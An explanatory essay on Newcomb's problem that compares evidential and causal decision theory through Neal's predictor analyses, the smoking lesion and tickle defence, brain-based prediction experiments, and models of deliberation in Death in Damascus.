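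Alternatively, she might know her group but not how its members tend to choose. Neal thinks few people have a good idea of this. He quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who at first assumed that almost everyone would take both boxes, so that a predictor could be right about 90 percent of the time by always forecasting two-boxing. If she is this uncertain, her own choice gives her a little evidence about what people like her do. Neal calculated how probable she should think it is that the forecast is right, if R is 0.7 and she starts with no idea how either group tends to choose. With two groups of equal size, the probability stays at 0.7. If one group has 80 percent of the population, it is 0.717 for someone who knows she is in that group and 0.631 for someone who knows she is in the other.

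Private facts about herself can have a similar effect. Suppose she develops a headache while deliberating, and the predictor knows nothing about headaches. In Neal's calculations, again with R at 0.7 and two equal groups, a private trait that half the population shares makes no difference. If only a fifth of people share it, the probability that the forecast is right falls to 0.562 for them, because the predictor's overall success is weaker evidence about unusual people. She might also think of a seemingly clever new argument for two-boxing and doubt that the predictor has allowed for it. The predictor can reduce such doubts by keeping its groups secret, or by making them so narrow that her supposed peculiarities might be common in her group.

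Neal's condition is stricter than EDT needs to recommend one-boxing. With these prizes, EDT recommends one-boxing whenever the probability of the million is more than 0.001 higher given one-boxing than given two-boxing. In the most extreme case in Neal's tables, a woman in a small group has definite prior opinions about how people choose. For her, the forecast is right with probability 0.769 if she one-boxes and only 0.287 if she two-boxes, so the probability that the million is there is 0.769 if she one-boxes and 0.713 if she two-boxes. The difference is worth $56,000 in expectation, far more than the $1,000 she would give up. Private knowledge can therefore weaken the evidence greatly without bringing EDT into agreement with CDT.

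The chooser needn't know why her choice and the forecast tend to match. Neal imagines a town of Norwegian and Italian families, who differ in religion, diet, reading and much else. The predictor might use church lists, library records, restaurant orders or bowling scores, any of which might correlate with how people reason about the boxes. Neal thinks that if the chooser could trace all the connections, she would clearly do best to take both boxes, so she should also take both when she can't. The philosopher Arif Ahmed, who defends evidential decision theory, rejects this kind of inference. Neal quotes him as saying that someone who learns how the common cause has affected her no longer has reason to treat her choice as a sign of what is in the box, so she faces a different problem.

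### The same forecast for everyone

In what Neal calls the impersonal version, the predictor samples a population, such as all the adults in Toronto, to find out which option most of them take. It doesn't examine the chooser. If most would one-box, it fills the opaque box for everyone, and otherwise for no one. The chooser learns how large the majority is but not which option it favours.

Suppose the majority is 90 percent. If she has no idea which way it goes, she should give each possibility a probability of 0.5. If she also considers herself a typical Torontonian, she should think that she has a 0.9 chance of one-boxing if most people one-box, and a 0.1 chance if most people two-box. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, the probability that most people one-box, given that she does, is

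(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

The same calculation gives a probability of 0.9 that the box is empty if she two-boxes. Under EDT, one-boxing is therefore worth $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000, as in the standard problem. But here the predictor has made no forecast about her in particular, and its survey would have had the same result whatever she did. So there can be strong evidence of what the predictor expected even if it has read nothing in her mind.

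Her choice would be weaker evidence if she had seen a poll of Torontonians or thought herself very unlike them. Neal therefore suggests using a population that people know little about, such as Canadians who bought a can of tomato soup in the past week.

In this version, two-boxers can explain why they aren't rich. Everyone in Toronto has the same amount in the opaque box, so two-boxers leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers. If the predictor visited many cities, half with one-boxing majorities and half with two-boxing majorities, one-boxers would be richer on average because most of them would live in cities with full boxes. But no one-boxer's choice would have caused the boxes in her city to be filled.

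Neal hopes the impersonal version will persuade people to two-box in the standard problem too. A one-boxer might accept his verdict about Toronto but still reject two-boxing in the standard problem, because there the predictor tries to fill the boxes differently for one-boxers and two-boxers, even if it can do so only by sorting them into groups.

### An experiment with an invented program

Shafir and Tversky (1992), in *Thinking through uncertainty*, gave 40 people a version of Newcomb's problem after several dozen questions about the Prisoner's Dilemma. (In that game, each of two players does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does.) The experimenters told participants that a program developed at MIT had analysed their answers and already predicted what they would do next. Box A contained 20 points, and Box B contained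 either 250 points or nothing. They also said that 92 percent of earlier participants who took only Box B had found 250 points in it, compared with 17 percent of those who took both boxes.

On these figures, the program was right about 92 percent of one-boxers and 83 percent of two-boxers. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), taking only Box B would be worth 230 points and taking both boxes 62.5. Twenty-six participants (65 percent) took only Box B, and 14 took both.

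No such program existed. According to the blog post *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, which discusses a book by Ahmed, this needn't matter, because anyone who believes that a predictor has forecast their choice already faces Newcomb's problem. But Neal points out other weaknesses. Only about a dollar was at stake, the whole session took about 40 minutes, and participants spent little time deliberating. It is also unclear whether they had good reason to think that the quoted accuracy applied to them in particular. (Ahmed suspected that they took the program to be detecting their first inclinations, though Neal sees little reason to think so.)

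Shafir and Tversky explained the one-boxing as "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as if they could influence something that has already happened, without believing that they can. But someone who followed EDT would also have taken only Box B, so the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations or show which choice is rational.

Afterwards, Shafir and Tversky found a simple rule that would have predicted people's choices from their earlier answers. It was correct for 70 percent of the one-boxers and 71 percent of the two-boxers (10 of only 14), well above the accuracy EDT requires. But they chose the rule using the same 40 people they tested it on, so it would probably be less accurate for other people.

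*Real-world implementation of Newcomb’s thought experiment, using mouse-tracking techniques* describes a later experiment that made real predictions. It tracked how participants moved a computer mouse during the explanation of the task and during the decision itself. The paper reports predicting choices with 73 percent accuracy before participants made them. Mouse-tracking is closer to observing someone's thinking than sorting her into a group would be. However, a single figure doesn't show how accurate the predictions were for one-boxers and two-boxers separately, and Newcomb's problem requires accurate predictions for both.

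### Signals in the brain

A predictor might also look for signs of the choice in the chooser's brain. *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (Soon, Brass and colleagues, 2008) describes an experiment using fMRI, which tracks blood flow in the brain. Participants pressed a left or a right button whenever they felt like it, then reported when they had consciously decided. Activity in the prefrontal and parietal cortex carried information about which button they would press up to 10 seconds before the time they reported. Medical Xpress (2008) gives the lead as 7 seconds; the longer figure allows for the delay between brain activity and the change in blood flow. A digest from the British Psychological Society adds that activity in the supplementary motor area predicted when people would press, up to five seconds before they consciously decided to.

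The forecasts of which button participants would press were right only 55–60 percent of the time, according to the review *Timing and awareness of movement decisions*, and guessing would be right about half the time. If choices between boxes could be predicted with even 55 percent accuracy, that would be enough for EDT to recommend one-boxing. But software that decodes brain activity has to learn from many examples. Participants can provide these by pressing buttons repeatedly, whereas the woman chooses between the boxes only once.

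In *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions*, Bode, He and colleagues (2011) repeated the experiment with a more powerful scanner. They focused on the frontopolar cortex, at the very front of the brain, where the earliest signals had appeared. Two of them, Soon and John-Dylan Haynes, had also worked on the original experiment, so the repeat wasn't fully independent.

Researchers disagree about what the early activity means. According to the critique *Free will debates*, most people assume that the brain is already processing the decision unconsciously, but other interpretations are possible. For instance, the activity could be a slight leaning that makes one button more likely without settling the choice, which would fit the modest accuracy of the forecasts. Medical Xpress quotes Soon and colleagues as saying that they didn't know where the brain makes the final decision, or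 whether a person could still reverse a decision the brain had prepared.

*The point of no return in vetoing self-initiated movements* (Schultze-Kraft, Birman and colleagues, 2015) tested whether people can cancel a movement after a computer has detected it coming. The computer's predictions relied on the readiness potential, a slow change in electrical activity over the brain's motor areas that usually comes before a voluntary movement. According to the review *Free Will and Neuroscience*, participants waited about two seconds after a green light, then pressed a floor button with one foot whenever they wanted. They earned points if they pressed it before a red light appeared. At first the red light came on at random. The researchers used recordings from this stage to train the computer to detect the readiness potential, and the computer then turned on the red light when it predicted a press.

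Participants could cancel the movement only if the red light came on more than about 200 milliseconds before it would have begun. *Probing for Intentions* attributes an earlier estimate of this cutoff, about 130 milliseconds, to Matsuhashi and Hallett. The Berlin group's summary in *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* adds that the cutoff probably varies from one attempt to the next.

So a machine can detect that someone is about to act while she can still stop. But these participants stopped because they saw a red light, not because they had reconsidered whether to press. The computer also predicted, imperfectly, only whether and when they would move, not which of two options they would choose.

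People seem to have little control over the signal. In the experiment reported in *Suppress Me if You Can*, participants saw the size of their readiness potential after each movement and tried to make it smaller. The researchers found no evidence that they could do so while still moving voluntarily. This might make the signal useful to a predictor guarding against tricks, but it may not appear before the kind of choice that matters here. The review *Consciousness, decision making, and volition* cites recent experiments suggesting that the readiness potential is absent before more deliberate choices. The woman may have a million dollars at stake and an hour to think, unlike someone choosing which button to press when the choice has no consequences.

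### Slezak's proposal

The philosopher Peter Slezak (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, criticised accounts such as Burgess's, in which an earlier brain state causes both the forecast and the choice. He argued that a predictor who scanned this earlier state would be reading the wrong one, because the only relevant brain state is the one at the moment of decision. He concluded that Newcomb's problem is incoherent and that the chooser is really playing a game against herself.

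An earlier state, or even membership of a group, can help predict a decision without being the decision itself. In Neal's example, knowing which of the two groups someone belongs to is enough for a predictor that only has to be right 77 percent of the time.

According to Neal, Slezak suggested in 2013 that a predictor could use electrical brain signals that reveal a decision 350 to 400 milliseconds before the person is aware of it. Neal, who insists on ample time to think, calls it "ridiculous" to leave less than half a second between the prediction and the choice. With Slezak's predictor, the woman would do nearly all her thinking before the prediction. Her deliberation would help produce the signal and so help cause the forecast in the ordinary way.

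The predictor could scan her earlier to give her more time. But even the 10 seconds in the button experiment would hardly be enough to consider the arguments, and those forecasts were only slightly better than guesses. If it scanned her before she had weighed any arguments, it could find at most something like a first inclination.

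## When the forecast rests on the first inclination

Suppose that the predictor has only the chooser's first inclination to go on. In this invented example, half of all choosers lean towards one box when they first see the problem, and half lean towards both. Ninety percent of each half end up doing what they first leaned towards. The predictor reads the inclination perfectly, forecasts that the chooser will follow it, and prepares the boxes before she has weighed any arguments. For every 1,000 choosers, this gives:

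| First inclination | Opaque box | End up taking one box | End up taking both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | $1,000,000 | 450 | 50 |
| Both boxes | Empty | 50 | 450 |

The predictor correctly predicts 450 of the 500 one-boxers and 450 of the 500 two-boxers, so R is 0.9. An outsider who knows only this would calculate the same EDT values as in the standard problem, and would be glad to hear that a friend had taken one box.

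Suppose the woman notices that she leans towards taking one box. If she knows how the predictor works, she knows that the opaque box contains $1,000,000. She will get $1,000,000 if she takes only that box and $1,001,000 if she takes both. If she had leaned towards taking both, she would know that the opaque box was empty, and would get $1,000 by taking both and nothing by taking only the opaque one. Either way, taking both pays $1,000 more, so she should do it according to EDT as well as CDT.

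With this predictor, she needn't worry that if she keeps thinking and ends up choosing both boxes, the opaque box will turn out to be empty. The million depends on an inclination she has already had, and she can learn nothing more about that inclination from how long she thinks or what she decides.

Even from her point of view, the predictor is still 90 percent accurate, because before she decides she can expect a 90 percent chance of following her inclination. But knowing her inclination violates Neal's condition, just as knowing her group did in his two-group example. Neal describes a similar case in which people choose at random. Half of them take one box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2, and the predictor can tell which half someone belongs to. The predictor is right 80 percent of the time, yet anyone who has settled on a 0.8 probability of taking one box can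 work out that the million is there.

The predictor doesn't have to read inclinations perfectly. If it reads them correctly 95 percent of the time, its accuracy is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86. As long as its misreadings are independent of who later changes their mind, a woman who leans towards taking one box should be 95 percent sure of the million, whichever option she takes. Her expected payoff is $950,000 from one-boxing and $951,000 from two-boxing.

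In the language of probability, her inclination screens off her choice from the contents of the box. Writing I for her inclination and M for the million being there, this means that

P(M | I & she one-boxes) = P(M | I & she two-boxes) = P(M | I)

Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, illustrates screening off with a more unusual signal. Suppose someone feels a tickle in her left little finger if and only if the predictor has put the million in the box. Once she knows whether she has the tickle, her choice gives her no further information about the million. Philosophers now use "tickle" for any signal that has this effect, including an urge or an inclination.

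### When choosers act on what they know

The example assumes that most people keep to their first inclination. But people who understand how the predictor works have a reason to switch if they first lean towards one box, though not if they lean towards both. If half of the people who lean towards one box switch, and nobody else does, the predictor will be right about 750 people in every 1,000. If they all switch, everyone will take both boxes and the predictor will be right about only 500, no better than chance.

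A predictor can therefore rely on first inclinations only if most choosers don't know its method or don't think carefully enough to exploit it. Neal considers the problem uninteresting if it excludes everyone inclined to think carefully. He says it would be ridiculous for academics to have spent 57 years asking what people should do if they aren't going to think very much.

A predictor can stay accurate about people who think carefully only if it forecasts where their deliberation will end. It might foresee that the woman will notice she is inclined to take only one box, conclude that the million is in the opaque box, and take both. It would then leave the opaque box empty. Her inclination would no longer show that the million was there, so she would be reversing it because of a false belief.

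### The smoking lesion and the tickle defence

Philosophers developed the argument about screening off mainly by discussing the smoking lesion problem, which is much like Spohn's story of a gene that causes both lung cancer and the desire to smoke. In Ahmed's version, which Neal quotes, Susan believes that smoking and lung cancer are correlated only because a lesion tends to cause both. She prefers to smoke whether or not she will get cancer, but avoiding cancer matters much more to her than smoking.

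As far as Neal knows, everyone accepts that Susan should smoke, since abstaining wouldn't remove the lesion. But on the simplest application of EDT, she should abstain, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. Critics of EDT regard this as a counterexample.

The usual reply is the tickle defence. The lesion most plausibly gets people to smoke by giving them a craving, and Susan can tell whether she has that craving. If she does, she already has evidence that she has the lesion, and smoking gives her no further evidence of it.

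Suppose that 200 people in 1,000 have the lesion. Of these, 180 have the craving, as do 80 of the 800 people without the lesion. Nine in ten people with the craving smoke, and so do one in ten people without it, whether or not they have the lesion.

| | With the lesion | Without the lesion | Share with the lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crave cigarettes and smoke | 162 | 72 | 69% |
| Crave cigarettes but don't smoke | 18 | 8 | 69% |
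| Don't crave them but smoke | 2 | 72 | 3% |
| Don't crave them and don't smoke | 18 | 648 | 3% |

Overall, 53 percent of smokers have the lesion, compared with 5 percent of non-smokers, so an outsider who saw Susan light a cigarette would have reason to worry about her. But Susan knows that she has the craving, and among people with the craving, smokers and non-smokers are equally likely to have the lesion. EDT therefore recommends that she smoke.

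The philosopher Ellery Eells developed the most thorough version of this defence in a 1981 article and his 1982 book, *Rational Decision and Causality*. In the book, he favours taking both boxes but disagrees with two-boxers who would give up EDT. He argues that EDT, properly applied, makes the same recommendations as CDT.

Not every common cause produces a craving or a twitch. Eells therefore relied on something he thought a sophisticated chooser would always have, which is knowledge of her own beliefs and desires. Philosophers call a full description of these a metatickle. Armendt (1988), in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, sets out the main ideas of the defence roughly as follows:

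1. A rational person's choice depends only on her beliefs, her desires and her rational deliberation, and she knows this.
2. She is fully aware, or aware enough, of her beliefs, desires and deliberation.
3. She may sometimes slip and do something other than what she chose, but she expects such slips to be symmetric, so they don't favour one act over the other.

Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, gives the steps from there. Let T describe Susan's beliefs and desires, and let L be her having the lesion. If the lesion can affect her choice only through her beliefs and desires, then once these are given, it makes no difference to how likely she is to smoke:

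P(she smokes | T & L) = P(she smokes | T & not L)

If the lesion gives no further information about whether she smokes, then her smoking gives no further information about the lesion:

P(L | T & she smokes) = P(L | T & she doesn't smoke)

The lesion is also the only connection between smoking and cancer, so

P(cancer | T & she smokes) = P(cancer | T & she doesn't smoke)

Susan knows T, so she should use these probabilities when she applies EDT. Smoking then has some benefit and no downside, so EDT recommends it. Eells applied the same reasoning to the boxes. Whatever allows the predictor to forecast the woman's choice must work through her beliefs and desires. She knows these, so her choice gives her no further evidence about whether the million is there, and she should take both boxes.

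This derivation assumes that the lesion is a common cause that accounts for the whole correlation between smoking and cancer. Eells and Sober, in *Common causes and decision theory* (1986), later defended EDT without that assumption. They present their remaining assumptions as claims about rational deliberation, not causation.

Armendt objects to the assumption about slips with a case from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, in which two similar prisoners each decide whether to inform on the other. Each knows his own beliefs and desires, and given these, his choice is no further evidence about the other's choice. But each might choose to inform and fail to, or choose not to and inform anyway, and if one slips, the other will probably slip the same way. Neither can remove this correlation by knowing himself better, because the slips don't come from his beliefs and desires.

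Eells and Sober had replied to such cases that decision theory is no use to someone who believes his act will fit the correlation however he deliberates. Armendt answers that only the most extreme tendency to slip makes deliberation pointless. With a milder tendency, the prisoner still has a decision to make, and EDT can still give him bad advice.

In a smoking version of the case, the gene affects whether someone who intends to smoke actually does. According to *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, Ahmed answers that the person is really choosing whether to try to smoke. Trying isn't evidence of the gene, even if succeeding is, so EDT recommends trying. This seems a good answer. In any case, failures to act as intended are unlikely to matter much in Newcomb's problem, since someone with plenty of time will seldom take the wrong number of boxes by accident.

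### Whether people know their own inclinations

The assumption about self-knowledge is harder to defend. *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* points out that decision theory requires people to choose the best act by their actual beliefs and desires, but doesn't require them to know what those are. Someone could choose well all her life without this knowledge, and according to many popular psychological theories, people act on desires they are unaware of.

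Ahmed suggests that a person who doesn't know about her desire to smoke would discover it by deliberating. As she decides to smoke, she becomes confident that she will, and so learns of the desire. *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* replies that this discovery comes at the wrong time. If she is certain that she will smoke, she has already made up her mind. If she is only fairly confident, actually smoking would still be bad news.

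Ahmed also has an argument that requires less self-knowledge. Suppose EDT did recommend abstaining, and Susan knows both that smoking is worse news than abstaining and that this would be her reason for abstaining. By abstaining, she would then learn only that she responds to bad news, which has nothing to do with whether she has the gene. Smoking would therefore not be bad news about the gene, which contradicts what she was supposed to know.

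The blog post tests this argument with a case called Smoking Lesion 2. People with the gene want to smoke so badly that they would rather smoke and get cancer than do neither. Everyone else has at most a weak desire to smoke. A woman without the gene doesn't know she lacks it, or how strong her desire is. If she abstains, she can be confident she doesn't have the gene, so EDT recommends abstaining, while CDT recommends smoking. She doesn't know that smoking is bad news, so Ahmed's argument doesn't apply to her. *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* leaves some doubt about whether the case is coherent. The case is certainly strange, because an overwhelming desire should be among the easiest to notice.

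A first inclination towards one box might be much fainter. After an hour of arguing with herself, the woman might not be sure which way she first leaned, or a predictor might detect a leaning she never noticed. If she has no idea which way she leaned, her choice is good evidence of it. In the example at the start of this section, she would then be in the outsider's position, and EDT would recommend one-boxing.

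She has to be remarkably sure of her inclination before this recommendation changes. Let q be her probability, before she chooses, that she first leaned towards one box. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the million is

0.9q / (0.9q + 0.1(1 − q)) if she one-boxes

0.1q / (0.1q + 0.9(1 − q)) if she two-boxes

| How sure she is that she leaned towards one box | P(million) if she one-boxes | P(million) if she two-boxes | EDT's advantage for one-boxing |
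|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.9000 | 0.1000 | $799,000 |
| 90% | 0.9878 | 0.5000 | $486,800 |
| 99% | 0.9989 | 0.9167 | $81,200 |
| 99.9% | 0.9999 | 0.9911 | $7,800 |
| 99.99% | 1.0000 | 0.9991 | −$110 |

If she is 99 percent sure of her inclination, EDT still favours one-boxing by about $81,000. She has to be about 99.99 percent sure before it recommends taking both boxes. Two-boxing would be slight evidence that she had misjudged her inclination, and with a million dollars at stake, even that small doubt can outweigh a gain of $1,000. So being "aware enough" of one's inclinations, as the tickle defence requires, may mean being almost certain of them.

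This matters for Ahmed's suspicion that Shafir and Tversky's participants took the program to be detecting their first inclinations. He argues that because they knew their current inclinations, they should take both boxes according to EDT as well as CDT, so the experiment wasn't a genuine Newcomb problem. Neal accepts that this would follow but doubts that participants saw the program that way.

What the experimenters told participants gives Ahmed limited support. The program made its prediction before participants saw the problem, so it couldn't have observed their first inclination, though it might have inferred one from their earlier answers. Participants might equally have thought that the program was forecasting their final choice. If Ahmed is right, the 65 percent who took one box went against both EDT and CDT, provided they were sure enough of their inclinations.

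### A lesion that affects the decision rule

The tickle defence also assumes that the common cause works through beliefs and desires, but the cause might instead affect how people reason. Two people could have the same desires and the same beliefs about smoking, yet choose differently because one follows CDT and the other EDT. Neal notes that Nozick discussed such a case in 1969 and seems to have found it as plausible as the others of its kind.

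Eells and Ahmed both considered this possibility and rejected it. Eells thought the common cause can't affect which decision rule a rational person uses. Khan quotes his explanation that a person's training, genetic make-up and whatever else makes her rational will overwhelm any influence from the common cause. A rational person who knows this will expect a lesion to change what she wants or believes, but not how she decides.

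Neal replies that this works only if everyone involved is perfectly rational and has settled on the right decision theory. Being generally sensible and trying to be rational isn't enough, because whichever answer to Newcomb's problem is correct, many careful people have been wrong about it for decades. So a lesion could influence which rule people adopt even if they all consider themselves rational.

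Ahmed objects that the lesion must also cause smoking in people who have never heard that smoking is a sign of it. Those people would make the same choice under CDT as under EDT, so the lesion can't be making them smoke by changing which theory they follow. Neal agrees that this rules out the decision rule as the way the lesion causes smoking in the case Ahmed had in mind. But he invents another case in which everyone knows about the correlation.

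In his story, everyone once believed that smoking was correlated with cancer but didn't cause it. At the time, no such correlation existed. Everyone wanted to smoke, but wanted much more to avoid cancer. Some people smoked and others abstained. Later, researchers found that the correlation had become real. They also ran a trial in which they randomly assigned people to smoke or abstain and enforced the assignments, and the two groups got cancer at the same rate. Interviews showed that smokers and non-smokers had the same beliefs and desires about smoking.

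Neal thinks the only possible explanation is that something like a lesion causes cancer and also inclines people towards a decision rule, such as CDT, that recommends smoking. He admits that this story is implausible, but not much more so than the usual one. Susan's desire to smoke isn't evidence that she has the lesion, because everyone wants to smoke. But deciding to smoke would be evidence that she has it, so EDT seems to recommend abstaining.

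If Susan already knows that she is a committed causal decision theorist, she has had the bad news before she decides whether to smoke, and that knowledge works as a tickle. But if she is still wondering which theory to accept, she will learn which rule she follows only by deciding. Neal's case is therefore most troublesome for people who haven't made up their minds about decision theory.

Neal thinks Susan should smoke in this version too. He compares her case to that of someone who notices that people who seem rational get cancer more often than people who seem irrational. That person would hardly expect to protect herself by choosing badly. He asks how a supporter of EDT could accept smoking when the lesion affects desires but reject it when the lesion affects the decision rule.

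A supporter could answer that in the ordinary case Susan has already learned the bad news from her craving, whereas in the new case she hasn't learned it yet. Neal suspects that this isn't why people think she should smoke in the ordinary case. He thinks they may be applying CDT intuitively and adding the tickle defence as an afterthought, which removes causation from their reasoning. If he is right, the judgement in favour of smoking should carry over to the new case.

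Ahmed's position is less settled than his objection suggests. Neal finds it odd that Ahmed himself, when discussing the Prisoner's Dilemma, argued that a common cause affecting how someone deliberates could undermine the tickle defence.

Newcomb's problem resembles the version in which the lesion affects the decision rule. All choosers want as much money as possible and believe the same things about the setup, so these desires and beliefs can't explain why some take one box and others take both. Neal expects much of a predictor's skill to come from forecasting which decision method each person will use, whether or not the method is rational. A first inclination might be a clue to that method, but people with the same first inclination can still reason differently. If the predictor can foresee some of these differences, a chooser who knows her first inclination can still learn something from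 her choice about what the box contains.

Knowing her beliefs and desires might still be enough if she takes account of how they change as she deliberates. Huttegger points out that Eells's basic argument leaves unclear whether the relevant beliefs and desires are the ones she starts with or ones that arise during deliberation. Richard Jeffrey, who developed EDT, held that people act on the beliefs and desires they have when they finish deliberating. He thought that by then a chooser's act gives her no new information.

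## What a chooser learns about the prediction while deliberating

Someone who hasn't decided can still have a view about what she will probably do, and that view changes as she weighs the arguments. If she knows how accurate the predictor is, her view of what is in the opaque box should change accordingly.

Suppose the woman knows that R is 0.9 but not how the predictor works. Let p be her current probability that she will end up one-boxing. The million could be there because she one-boxes and the predictor was right, or because she two-boxes and the predictor was wrong. So

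P(M) = 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p)

While she is evenly split, p and the probability of the million are both 0.5. If she then remembers Nozick's argument for taking both boxes and p drops to 0.2, the probability of the million drops to 0.26.

| p (one-boxing) | P(million) | U(one box) | U(both boxes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.74 | $740,000 | $741,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 0.2 | 0.26 | $260,000 | $261,000 |

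The chooser has revised her forecast of her own choice, and with it her estimate of what the predictor foresaw, but the money in the boxes is unchanged. Under CDT, two-boxing is still worth $1,000 more than one-boxing. EDT's values for the two options don't change, because each is calculated on the assumption that she has chosen that option.

If she stops thinking at 0.5 to keep her confidence from falling further, she still has to choose. Her probability of the million then becomes 0.9 if she takes one box and 0.1 if she takes both, just as it would after another hour of thought.

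She also can't expect, on balance, that more thinking will bring bad news. If her probability of the million is 0.5 and she expects further thought to settle the matter, that probability is equally likely to rise to 0.9 or fall to 0.1, which averages to its current value. If she knows that arguments like Nozick's usually win her over, p should have been below 0.5 from the start.

All this assumes Neal's condition that nothing she discovers about herself changes the 0.9. Someone who leans towards both boxes for an hour and then takes one should therefore be as confident of the million as someone who takes one immediately.

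### Death in Damascus

In Newcomb's problem, CDT's advice is the same whatever p is, but it depends on p in Death in Damascus, a case that Gibbard and Harper discussed. In Khan's version, Tereza meets Death in Damascus, and he tells her that he is coming for her tomorrow. Death's appointment book specifies a time and a place, and he reliably predicts where people will be. Tereza can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. She will die if she is in the city where Death has his appointment, and live otherwise.

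Suppose that Death is right with probability 0.9 whichever city she chooses, and that surviving is worth 10 to her and dying 0. If p is now the probability that she will stay, the probability that Death will be in Damascus is 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p), as with the million. Staying pays off if he is in Aleppo and fleeing pays off if he is in Damascus, so under CDT

U(stay) = 10 × (0.1p + 0.9(1 − p)) = 9 − 8p

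U(flee) = 10 × (0.9p + 0.1(1 − p)) = 1 + 8p

| p (staying) | P(Death in Damascus) | U(stay) | U(flee) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.74 | 2.6 | 7.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.58 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 0.42 | 5.8 | 4.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 7.4 | 2.6 |

If Tereza is fairly sure that she will stay, CDT recommends fleeing. As she becomes more inclined to flee, she gets more confident that Death will be in Aleppo, and CDT starts to recommend staying. The two options have equal expected utility only at p = 0.5.

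Deliberating doesn't affect the appointment book in Death in Damascus or the contents of the box in Newcomb's problem. The advice changes only in Death in Damascus, because the better city depends on where Death is, whereas two-boxing pays $1,000 more whether or not the million is there.

At this balance, CDT values each option at 5, as if Tereza had an even chance of surviving, although she knows that Death is right nine times in ten. EDT values each option at 1, which matches her real prospects. A causal decision theorist can answer that the 5 is only for comparing the two cities with Death's location held fixed, and is not a forecast of how she will fare.

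### Where deliberation should stop

Khan reports that Gibbard and Harper thought CDT was right to leave Tereza without a stable choice, because she would wish she had chosen differently whichever city she picked. Other philosophers have tried to say where her deliberation should settle.

Brian Skyrms modelled deliberation as a gradual process. His early work on it used a case of the same form, the mean demon, as Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, points out. Applied to Tereza, the process goes like this:

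1. She starts with some probability of staying, say 0.8.
2. From this she works out how likely Death is to be in each city, and so what each option is worth.
3. Fleeing looks better, so she lowers her probability of staying a little, say to 0.7, instead of deciding outright to flee.
4. She repeats the calculation with the new figure. Fleeing is now worth 6.6 and staying 3.4, so she lowers it again, and she continues until neither option looks better.

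She settles at 0.5, and would have risen to it if she had started at 0.2. In Skyrms's model she is then undecided, because her only options are to stay or flee.

Huttegger explains that, for the philosopher James M. Joyce, a decision is fully rational only if the chooser has used all the information available to her, including what her own leanings show about where Death will be. Tereza therefore shouldn't act on her calculation at 0.8, because she can still learn from it. Once she reaches the balance and has nothing more to learn, Khan says, Joyce permits either city, and if she has a randomising device, she may use it to pick one with the balancing probabilities.

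Arntzenius (2008), in *No Regrets*, doesn't want to rely on such a device, because people rarely have one and having one would give Tereza many more options, which would change the problem. He starts from the principle that a rational person shouldn't be able to foresee regretting her decision. If Tereza became certain that she would flee, she would regret it at once, whereas a causal decision theorist who settles on two boxes in Newcomb's problem would not. At a probability of 0.5, Tereza has nothing to regret. Arntzenius proposes that rational people finish deliberating with balanced probabilities of this kind. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a balance exists if the chooser has finitely many options, the world has finitely many relevant states, and she revises her probabilities smoothly.

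On this view, decision theory evaluates how confident people should be about what they will do, instead of which act is rational. Arntzenius admits that this is odd. The view gives Tereza no advice about which city to choose.

Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, argues that in many such cases Arntzenius's proposal depends on miscalculating expected utilities, and tentatively prefers Joyce's. Armendt's view is less demanding than Joyce's and, according to Huttegger, lets a rational chooser stop deliberating early if further thought would not be worth it.

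### Skyrms's argument against the tickle defence

Skyrms also used gradual deliberation to test the tickle defence. Eells and Jeffrey thought that once a chooser had finished deliberating, she would learn nothing more about the forecast from her choice. As Huttegger reconstructs the argument, Skyrms showed that her deliberation might never reach that point.

With these prizes, EDT favours one-boxing as long as P(M | she one-boxes) exceeds P(M | she two-boxes) by more than 0.001. With R at 0.9, the difference is 0.8. If it stays at 0.8 while she deliberates, the woman grows steadily more confident that she will one-box, and eventually one-boxes.

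Eells and Jeffrey expected the gap to close as she learned about her own attitudes, and expected her to be nearly certain of her choice by the end. Skyrms therefore made the gap depend on p, so that it is wide while she is undecided and closes smoothly as p approaches 0 or 1.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the gap is 3.2 × p × (1 − p), which is 0.8 when p is 0.5. The woman starts undecided and prefers one box, so p rises. When p reaches about 0.9997, the gap has shrunk to 0.001 and the options are worth the same. She would prefer both boxes if p rose further, which would lower it, and one box if p fell, which would raise it. She therefore stays there, almost sure of one-boxing but, as Skyrms put it, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". She would end up two-boxing only if she had started out more than about 99.97 percent sure that she would.

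In that state EDT arguably permits one-boxing, and CDT never does, so the two theories still disagree.

Eells replied with a model in which the chooser feels some urgency to act and avoids indecision as time runs out. He argued that she would then take both boxes. Huttegger objects that EDT doesn't represent being hasty or slow in a person's preferences, so Eells had in effect proposed a new decision theory. Huttegger also doubts that urgency alone would favour two boxes over one. In the example above, someone who was 99.97 percent sure of one-boxing and had to hurry would presumably one-box.

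### Huttegger's model

Huttegger keeps Skyrms's rule for changing p but no longer makes the gap depend on it. His reason is that deliberation needn't end in certainty. A chooser could learn everything about her attitudes and still be undecided.

The model tracks three probabilities: p, P(M | she one-boxes) and P(M | she two-boxes). Deliberation goes as follows:

1. The woman calculates what each option is worth under EDT, using her current probabilities, and shifts p towards the better one.
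2. She learns something about her own inclinations from doing this. The more she knows about them, the less her choice could add, so the two conditional probabilities move towards each other.
3. She calculates again. Even if the options now come out equal, she keeps examining her attitudes while any gap remains.
4. Once the gap has closed, it doesn't reopen.

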